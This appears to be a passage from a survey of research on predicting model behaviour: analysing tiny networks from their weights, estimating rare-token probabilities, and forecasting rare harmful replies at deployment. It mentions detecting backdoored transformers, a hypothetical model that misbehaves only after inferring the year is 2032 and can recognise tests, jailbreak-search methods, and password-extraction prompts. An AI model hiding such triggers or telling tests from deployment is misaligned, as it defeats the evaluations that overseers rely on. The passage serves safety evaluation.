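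The weights of the trained network follow the same pattern of signs (after a rescaling that doesn't affect the output), but they aren't exactly 1 and −1. To find out how often it is wrong, picture every possible input as a point on a plane, with x₀ along one axis and x₁ along the other. ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, and the network never adds a constant, so the plane splits into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the second logit minus the first is

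Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. The network should pick the first position, which means a negative Δ, whenever x₀ is smaller than x₁.

In four of the wedges, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. In these wedges a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the line where the network changes its answer, a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, is tilted very slightly from x₀ = x₁. The network is wrong only for inputs between the two lines.

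The slopes of the lines differ by about 1/2,048. For a line at 45 degrees, this is an angle of half that size, or 1/4,096 of a radian. There is one sliver between the lines on each side of the origin, so their combined angle is 1/2,048. The two inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers, which makes every direction on the plane equally likely, and a full circle has 2π radians. The error rate is therefore

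(1/2,048) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate, and the derivation takes only a few operations. Random testing would need about 13,000 inputs on average to find one error, and many more to estimate the rate well.

Hilton also uses a method called surprise accounting to judge whether this counts as fully understanding the network. The method measures, in bits, how much coincidence an explanation relies on. A fact that had a one-in-two chance of being true counts as one bit, and a fact with a 1 in 2,048 chance counts as 11. The total also includes any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once the explanation is known. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

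For the ten-weight network, specifying the signs and rough sizes of the weights takes 14 bits. Comparing a₀ and a₁ in four wedges adds 4 more, and the two near-equalities add 11 each. The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left over because the calculation was nearly exact. Hilton finds it plausible that training applied about this much selection, since it probably had to push a₀ and a₁ close together. Nobody has measured that amount directly, so the conclusion is partly a judgement.

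### Where the explanations run out

The number of wedges grows exponentially with depth, so going through them one by one would be infeasible in a much deeper network. The next network has four hidden neurons, 32 weights and an accuracy of 98.5% on lists of three numbers. Even at this size, the researchers used approximate symmetries to handle several cases at once. Their method of estimating the network's accuracy was about as efficient as testing it on random inputs. They also understood the network well enough to build a better one by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

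Researchers have not yet fully explained a network with 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights. It reads ten numbers and correctly identifies the second-largest 95.3% of the time. Some of its neurons are easy to interpret. One holds roughly the largest number read before the latest one, and several others compare the latest number with the maximum of the list with one item left out. These maxima are useful because, when the item left out is the largest number, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. A hand-built network that uses this idea throughout is 99% accurate, but it needs 22 hidden neurons.

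The researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in their hand-built network. Eleven of the 16 trained neurons are mostly too densely connected to separate into simple parts, and the approximations get worse as the neurons get more complicated. Knowing roughly what five neurons do is not enough to give an accuracy of 95.3%.

Random-input testing does not have this difficulty. With 10,000 inputs, its typical error would be about 0.2 percentage points, and the test would take about 30 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. In January 2026, Hilton challenged other researchers to match this accuracy with a mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of computation. The method has to work on average over slightly altered versions of the network, so that nobody can win by a lucky guess.

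Several people have since explained more of the network. For example, one group of neurons seems to depend mainly on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and on how long ago the largest appeared. But these findings came partly from watching the network run, and no one appears to have published an estimate that meets the challenge. Hilton says such an estimate would be a major research breakthrough.

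### Predictors trained on other networks

A predictor trained on many other networks can also predict a network's behaviour from its weights, without explaining how the network works. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, each with 4,970 weights, using different settings and four sets of images. For each set of images, they then trained a predictor on half of the networks and tested it on the other half.

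The predictor used only 56 summary numbers for each network, such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer. It accounted for 98.4% of the variation in the networks' accuracy on one set of small photographs, slightly more than a predictor that used all the weights. Part of this success must come from recognising failed training runs, since many of the networks had learned almost nothing and were right about 10% of the time, while the best reached 56%.

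This is a statistical prediction, because it relies on new networks resembling the ones the predictor learned from. The predictor doesn't deduce from the weights how a network classifies any image, so it can miss changes in behaviour that such a deduction would reveal. Suppose someone rearranges the outputs of one of the better classifiers, so that it labels cats as ships and ships as frogs. The real accuracy collapses, but the predicted accuracy stays the same because the averages and spreads of the weights in each layer haven't changed.

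Predictors of this kind can still be useful where nobody knows which inputs to test. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights to answer questions about transformers with about 2,000 weights. The transformers used as training examples had harmless defects and no backdoors. Given one clean network and one with a common kind of backdoor, the model rated the second as more suspicious 93% of the time. Across four kinds of backdoor, it did so 81% of the time. At a setting that caught 94% of the common kind, it wrongly flagged 20% of clean networks. Kabra and colleagues say that the model detects statistical traces of backdoors, not the mechanism itself.

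They had first trained the same kind of model to calculate a small transformer's output from its weights. It reached 99% accuracy on new networks, but only after they split each calculation into five steps and used ordinary code for the rest. The model, which had 3 billion weights, needed five forward passes to reproduce one pass of a network more than a million times smaller. A language model can therefore learn to do the arithmetic, but predicting the output this way is far slower than running the network.

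### Giving a language model the weights as text

In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could read the behaviour of small networks from their weights without being specially trained to do so. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), they gave it the weights of four game-playing networks as text, and it correctly named all four games without a list to choose from. They did tell it in the prompts what each type of input represented, such as obstacles or moving objects.

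In November, Ahmed tested how much of this ability comes from the weights (*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, 2026). Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, but no tools, class names or way to run the networks.

Some of Claude's correct conclusions must have come from the numbers. For example, Ahmed had stopped training one network after three updates. Certain stored values in such a network start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each update, so after three updates they should be near 0.9³, or 0.729. Claude found values close to this and correctly estimated that there had been about three updates.

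Claude was much less reliable at working out what the networks did. It recognised classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a famous set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and named all ten classes in order. Ahmed then rearranged the outputs of one of these networks, which left its accuracy unchanged. Claude still grouped the four vehicle outputs together, but it gave them the names that their new positions have in the standard order. It therefore labelled an output for cars "deer", and all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong. It also mistook a network that sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photos, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

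Claude had apparently recognised a familiar kind of network and filled in the rest from memory. This method is statistical, like Unterthiner and colleagues' predictor, but it relies on general training instead of a collection of labelled networks. Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. Network size seems to matter. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a test by Liu and Yang in which GPT-6 Astra, also without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457.

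The results change when a language model can write programs, because it can then do the deduction in code. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems about small networks. The model could analyse the weights with its own code and run a network at most 50 times, but it could not train anything. In some problems it had to build or repair a network, and in others it had to analyse one, for example by finding the highest output that a six-layer network can produce from inputs within given limits.

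Astra solved all 448 problems whose answer follows from the weights and the problem statement alone, some with exact proofs. The networks were small, so this is consistent with such problems being hard in general. When the answer depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra had not seen, such as photographs of pets, it solved 514 of 742 problems, or 69%. The researchers left out another 149 failures because nobody had shown that those problems could be solved under the rules.

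Part of the difference is that the weights don't describe the inputs a model will receive. No formula describes photographs of pets or the prompts people type into a chatbot, so even someone who understood a classifier completely could not calculate its accuracy on pet photographs from the weights alone.

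## Estimating how often a small language model produces a rare token

We can estimate how often a model gives a certain output by running it on random inputs and counting, but this fails when the output is too rare for the number of runs. Suppose a token gets the highest logit on one input in ten million. There is a 99.3% chance that this never happens in 65,536 runs, and we can't distinguish the token from one that gets the highest logit on one input in 10^20 if both counts are zero.

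*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls the task of improving on counting "low probability estimation". Unlike cumulant propagation, the paper's methods run the model, but far fewer times than counting would need. An output too rare to appear in tests can still matter, because a model in public use may handle far more inputs than its testers tried, and because some users search for inputs that trigger that output.

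### The experiment

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers, each with vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They looked only at the first token the model produced after the input and used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

Eight recipes generate random inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. One recipe draws English words according to how common they are. Another draws pieces of Python code and always ends with a colon. A third starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with capital letters and punctuation. Every recipe draws each token independently of the others, so the inputs contain the right kinds of token in a meaningless order.

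To find the true frequencies, the researchers ran each model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counted how often each token had the highest output score. They picked up to 256 target tokens for each model and distribution, all with frequencies between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They limited each estimation method to roughly 2^16 (65,536) model runs. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

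### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests the model on inputs that make the rare event more likely, then corrects the estimate for the change in inputs. Suppose we want to know the chance that eight fair dice all show six, which is about one in 1.7 million. We could throw loaded dice that each show six 90% of the time, so that all eight show six in 43% of throws. Fair dice would get eight sixes 1/723,000 as often, so we count each success as 1/723,000. If 43 of 100 throws succeed, the estimate is 43 ÷ 723,000 ÷ 100, or about one in 1.7 million.

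To estimate how often a language model produces a rare token, we can sample inputs from a new distribution that makes the token more common. We weight each input on which the model produces the token by its probability in the original distribution divided by its probability in the new one, and count every other input as zero. The mean over all samples is right on average, provided that the new distribution can generate every input on which the model produces the token.

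A single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose eight ones also count as a success, which doubles the true probability, and each loaded die shows a one only 2% of the time. We will practically never see eight ones, so our estimate will be half the true probability. If we did see them, that one throw would count as 23 million successes. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. A good new distribution raises the probability of every way the event can happen by a similar factor, including the ways that are hard to find.

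Wu and Hilton tried two versions of importance sampling. The first makes a token more common at positions where it raises the target token's logit. It estimates this effect using gradients, which measure how the logit responds to small changes in the input. Because it adjusts each position separately, it misses combinations, such as a logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. The second version, Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling, can find such combinations. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, and more often visits inputs that give the target a higher logit. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from a method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules.

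### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a probability distribution to the activations or logits, and calculates how often the target token would have the highest logit under that distribution. It therefore doesn't need to find any input on which the token has the highest logit. The simplest version, which fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, was barely better than guessing. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton says the researchers' Gaussian models of the logits did not capture the extremes, which are what matter for rare events.

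The better version, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's final vector for each of 65,536 inputs. It splits each vector into a part along a single direction and a remainder. That direction is chosen because it is the shortest path to activations that make the model output the target token. The method then combines every first part with every remainder, which gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and finds the share that would produce the target token. Sorting lets it compute this share without checking each vector individually.

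Suppose the target wins only when both parts are unusually high, and each is high on one input in 3,000. If the parts are independent, both are high on one input in nine million, so 65,536 runs will probably include no such input. But each part will be high in about 22 of those runs. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the target wins in about 22 × 22 = 484 of them, or one in 8.9 million.

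The method works best when both parts contribute about equally. Wu and Hilton calculate how many runs it needs in a simplified Gaussian case. For an event with probability 10^-9, their formulas give about 32,000 runs if the contributions are equal, 100,000 if one part counts twice as much as the other, and a billion if only one part matters.

The parts also have to be independent, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more runs, its accuracy improved at first but then levelled off below that of importance sampling. They concluded that the independence assumption was the main problem, because extra runs would have fixed an unequal split.

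### Scoring estimates of rare events

Squared error, which the Brier score uses, is unsuitable for such small probabilities. If the true probability is 10^-7, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10^-14, about 80 times smaller than that of an estimate of 10^-6. Wu and Hilton instead used a rule called Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0, and higher scores are worse. With p = 10^-7, a tenfold overestimate scores 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4, and a tenfold underestimate scores 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. The difference grows with the size of the error. A thousandfold overestimate scores about 6, and a thousandfold underestimate scores about 992.

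An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling often returned zero because it found no input on which the model produced the token. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula that turns zeros into small positive numbers. They fitted the formula separately for each method and input distribution, using the true probabilities of the other target tokens. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions after this adjustment. The constant guess replaces counting, which would nearly always return zero.

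| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates for all three models. The version that treats tokens separately was best for the smallest model and the Metropolis–Hastings version was best for the largest, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Even the best score for the four-layer model, 1.48, is the same as that of a method whose estimates are all about eleven times too high or all about four times too low.

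### Events that a search cannot find

Wu and Hilton still think methods like activation extrapolation are worth developing, because importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that cause the event. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would return zero. But we can estimate the probability of that code as 1 in 2^256 by treating the output as random.

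Hilton's talk gives an example closer to AI safety, in which a model behaves well until it infers from its input that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake news from 2032, but a capable model might detect the test from inconsistencies in the text. Someone who looked inside the model might find three neurons that check different details, such as the president's name, and see that the model would misbehave if all three were active together. An estimator could then give that combination a probability above zero, even if nobody could write a text that produces it.

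Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which developers already do by finding inputs that cause failures and training on them. A method that doesn't need to find such inputs could reduce the probability of failures that no search has found.

Quadratic logit decomposition is only a small step in this direction. As a member of Hilton's audience pointed out, it uses only the model's final vector, so it wouldn't find three neurons in the middle of a network. But it can reuse the same 65,536 runs for every target token, while importance sampling needs new runs for each.

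### Splitting a rare event into stages

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to Wu and Hilton's adjustment because it requires true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Their own scoring rule needs no adjustment:

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q

A small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much more an underestimate adds to the loss than an overestimate does. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, an underestimate and an overestimate by the same factor give almost the same loss, about 3 for a tenfold error. For a true probability of 10^-7 and the values of ε that Parulekar and Liu used, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 330 with α = 1.5 and about 300,000 with α = 2.

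They also introduced a new estimation method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of likelier stages. It looks for rare activations instead of rare texts:

1. Start with 2,000 of the model's final vectors from ordinary random inputs. Score each vector by the target's logit minus the highest other logit, which is normally negative.
2. Keep the 40% with the highest scores, and copy them at random until there are 2,000 again.
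3. Change each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the lowest score kept in step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero, where the target wins. Multiply together the shares that survived each stage.

Estimating the probability of a one-in-ten-million event takes about 18 stages, since 0.4^18 is about 7 × 10^-8, and each stage is easy to measure.

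Step 3 needs a formula for how common each possible vector is. Parulekar and Liu use a distribution in which extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian, and they treat the vector's coordinates as independent after rescaling. The method therefore also assumes independence, and it may find vectors that no real text would produce. In a check on 12 target tokens with random hexadecimal inputs, a Gaussian formula gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 11 tokens, while the formula they chose did so for only one.

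They tested the methods on Wu and Hilton's models and distributions. The table shows average losses for the four-layer model.

| Method | Equal costs (α = 1.5) | Underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 28 | 4,547 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 47 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 707 | 538,000 |

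Multilevel splitting is best when the score penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, but quadratic logit decomposition is best when it penalises underestimates more. The ranking also reverses for the one-layer model, while for the two-layer model the methods nearly tie under equal penalties. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Multilevel splitting is right more often on average, but some of its estimates are far too low, and these dominate its score when α is 2.

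Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison but worst in Parulekar and Liu's, because Parulekar and Liu no longer adjust its estimates of zero. They also fixed a bug in the code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved that method's results.

They recommend choosing a method based on how harmful each kind of error would be. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic outputs might accept false alarms and prefer the method that overestimates. But the auditor could instead multiply the estimates from multilevel splitting by a safety factor, so the reversal doesn't show that quadratic logit decomposition gives more information about a token's probability.

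All these estimates are still rough. With equal costs, a loss of 28 corresponds to every estimate being wrong by a factor of about 250, although a few very bad estimates may account for much of the average loss. Multilevel splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as quadratic logit decomposition.

The true probabilities are uncertain too. The model produces a token with a probability of 10^-9 only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the token's measured frequency is typically off by about half. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times, multilevel splitting no longer consistently outperformed quadratic logit decomposition with equal compute. It did better mainly on the rarer of the remaining tokens.

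### From one token to whole replies

These experiments concern a single output token from models with at most four layers, on inputs that, unlike real prompts, consist of independently drawn tokens. A company worried about one particular token could block it, but the failures that matter usually involve long replies or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second language model could define more realistic events, for example by judging whether a piece of code contains a bug, but they did not test this.

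Later studies estimate the probability of rare events in whole replies. They keep the prompt fixed, so the randomness comes from token sampling, and their results don't show how often the event happens across different prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often models give harmful replies to requests from a safety benchmark. For most requests, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. But 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000.

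*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of splitting to unfinished replies. Suppose a model has started 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to become toxic. The method might continue 50 copies of those two in total and only 50 of the other 98. The 50 copies share the two replies' original weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. The estimated probability of a toxic reply is the total weight of the replies that turn out toxic. This estimate is right on average however the method picks the promising replies, but a poor choice makes it less precise.

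Yang and colleagues studied even rarer events. They slightly retrained a copy of the model to make the event more likely, sampled replies from the copy, and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They tested this on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million weights, and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens.

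The chance that a rare token appears in a text is easy to check, because each forward pass gives the token's probability even when the model samples a different one. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears or the text ends gives an estimate of that chance, correct on average. For the rarest events in GPT-2's 50-token texts, this method gave reference values with a typical error below 1%. There is no equally simple sum for an event such as "the reply is harmful".

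After retraining, Yang and colleagues needed only 128 sampled texts to estimate the probability of a GPT-2 event in the range 10^-9 to 10^-7. About 95% of their estimates were within a factor of 15 of the reference value. Even including retraining, which took another 38,400 texts per event, the method used less than 1/800 of the computation that counting would need for similar accuracy. The advantage was much smaller for events in which three given tokens had to appear in any order. The method was 11 times as efficient as counting for the rarest of five such events, which had a probability of about four in a million, but it took more computation than counting for the other four.

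## Forecasting rare failures at deployment from a small test

A developer may test a chatbot on a thousand prompts before releasing it to people who will send billions. Even if every test reply is harmless, the developer doesn't know whether the chatbot will give a harmful one after release.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such failures for Anthropic's commercial models. Unlike the methods for estimating how often a model produces one rare token, theirs doesn't use the model's internal activations, only its replies or token probabilities. It measures how close a prompt comes to causing a failure, even when no failure occurs.

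### Measures of risk

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled reply to it shows a given behaviour. If 3 of 1,000 sampled replies contain information that the model should refuse to give, this probability is about 0.003.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much a test with one reply per prompt can miss. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

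Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk for a deployment with n prompts:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model replies once to every prompt. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

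These measures can differ widely. Suppose each of 10,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The worst-query risk is then only 1 in 10,000, and the behaviour frequency is zero for any threshold above that, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

In practice, much of the risk comes from the few prompts most likely to elicit a failure. A deployment of 100,000 prompts will include, on average, one prompt from the riskiest 0.001%. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including one, so the developer has to estimate the risk of such prompts from less risky ones.

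### Extending a line through the highest scores

Hydrologists face a similar problem when they estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood from 50 years of records. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the maximum of many random quantities, much as the bell curve describes their sum. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation probabilities, after a transformation, lead to the form known as the Gumbel distribution. Their method has five steps (all logarithms are natural):

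1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share S of all prompts would score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is about 1/1,001 for the highest score, 2/1,001 for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
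5. To forecast the score that one prompt in n exceeds, set S to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability as p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of 10^-6 or more, and the riskiest 0.1% have 10^-4 or more. For simplicity, we can draw the line through these two points instead of ten.

| Riskiest share of prompts | Score at the boundary | Elicitation probability at the boundary |
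|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1% | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01% (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 0.001% (forecast) | −1.41 | 0.017 |

Each row adds 0.41 to the score, which is the same as writing the probability as a power of ten and multiplying the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4, −2.67 and −1.78. The forecast is therefore that a deployment of 100,000 prompts will include one that succeeds about once in 60 attempts, although a test of 1,000 prompts would probably include none that succeeds much more often than once in 10,000.

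The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 1. If we extended the exponents themselves in a straight line, they would go from −6 to −4, −2 and 0, so the forecast for the riskiest 0.001% would be certain failure, and the next row would have a probability above 1. The forecast is quite sensitive to the test results. If the riskiest 0.1% had started at 0.00005 instead of 0.0001, the last figure in the table would be 0.006 instead of 0.017.

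The argument for using a Gumbel distribution in particular is an analogy. Choosing the most effective of n prompts is a little like taking n steps of optimisation, and when developers train language models, the logarithm of the error falls roughly linearly as the logarithm of the computation rises. This is a reason to try the method, but only experiments can show whether it works.

### How accurate the forecasts were

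Jones and colleagues chose 19 requests for information about dangerous chemical or biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to make forecasts, then compared these with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

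Sampling many replies to every prompt would have taken too much compute. For most experiments, the researchers instead wrote one sentence containing the requested information and computed the probability that the model would reply with exactly that sentence. This takes a single forward pass because the model doesn't have to generate the sentence. It wouldn't work for a model that first writes a chain of thought, since the probability of the sentence would depend on which chain came before it.

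For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, which gave ordinary prompts as much influence as extreme ones. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (50) | 2.4 (240) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (6) | 3.7 (4,500) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (20) | 2.5 (330) |

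The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Raising the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 cut the average error from about 2.0 to 1.3, but hardly improved the bell-curve forecasts.

The line underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. Even a perfect curve would underestimate more often than not, because the forecast is of the level that one prompt in n exceeds, and the highest of n prompts is above that level 63% of the time. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time, which understates how far their method leans towards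 overestimates.

The advantage was largest for behaviour frequency. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one key word, given the start of the sentence, because whole sentences were too improbable to reach thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9. A curve that rises slightly too slowly at the top crosses the threshold much too late, so a moderate error in the scores becomes a very large error in the frequency.

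A model can give the same information in many ways, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment on whole replies. They sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each prompt and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of worst-query risk for up to 10,000 prompts were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the highest elicitation probability in the test was also the highest in deployment gave a factor of about 3. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. The errors were smaller partly because the probabilities were higher. A forecast of 0.4, for example, cannot be too low by more than a factor of 2.5, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

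The method also worked on prompts that were not attacks. The researchers wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that an app developer gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions such as whether it would accept a temporary shutdown. The method's forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, while the bell-curve forecast was off by 0.12. When they combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well.

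None of these deployments was real, and none was more than 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions of prompts, but checking this would mean running the model on that many. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, and did not study what happens when the two differ.

### Prompts that the test set lacks

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real users' prompts that were marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They forecast how likely a model was to start its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion weights, the forecast of the highest elicitation probability was too low. In one of the worse cases it was about 60 times too low, even though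 the deployment set was only eight times as large as the test set.

One possible cause is curvature. The method assumes that the highest scores lie on a straight line, so if they rise faster than that, the forecast will be too low.

The test may also miss a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 uses a trick that works unusually well on the model. A test of 500 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, but a deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about 20. The scores of ordinary prompts may carry no information about the trick, in which case no method could forecast its effect from the test alone.

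Schwarzer and Niekum also identify an error in the opposite direction. In a test of 100 prompts, the method assumes that 1 prompt in 101 would reach the highest score observed. The true fraction varies by chance, but its average on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 180. The method therefore usually overestimates how common the top score is, which makes the forecast rise too fast. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

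These errors can occur even when test and deployment prompts come from the same population. If the populations differ, Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the highest scores in the two can be arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment, no matter how similar the populations are by two standard measures. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attempt, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled.

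The wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. *Estimating Tail Risks* used a language model to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A developer who tests only one wording of each request could therefore badly underestimate the risk from people who ask the same thing differently.

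They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict how likely the worst of the remaining 70% was to exceed various levels of risk, and the predictions were close. Their estimates covered any harmful reply rather than one fixed sentence, which removes a weakness of Jones and colleagues' main experiments. But this was much easier than forecasting a real deployment, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and the random split meant that versions of the same request would usually have been in both.

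Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They retrained a model with 600 million weights to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this cut the squared error for new passwords by a factor of about 60. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

Such training can go wrong because making failures more common can also make them easier to forecast. In a trial without safeguards, the forecast became more accurate, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks changes that would raise a prompt's risk score. The approach may be useful to developers, but it doesn't help anyone who has to predict a model's behaviour without changing the model.

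### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make test prompts more like deployment prompts by taking them from an earlier deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took ChatGPT conversations with one model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the next model write the reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind was its forecast rate in deployment. This is random-input testing with a realistic distribution of inputs, and it does not extrapolate to rarer events.

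The forecasts for three releases in the GPT-5 series were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI later measured in real use. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual tests also cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests, which consist of prompts that caused failures before.

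It was harder to beat the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replayed conversations gave a better forecast than this for 11 of the 20 kinds, but they were no better on average. They did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues fixed these forecasts before looking at the results, although GPT-5.4 was already in use by then.

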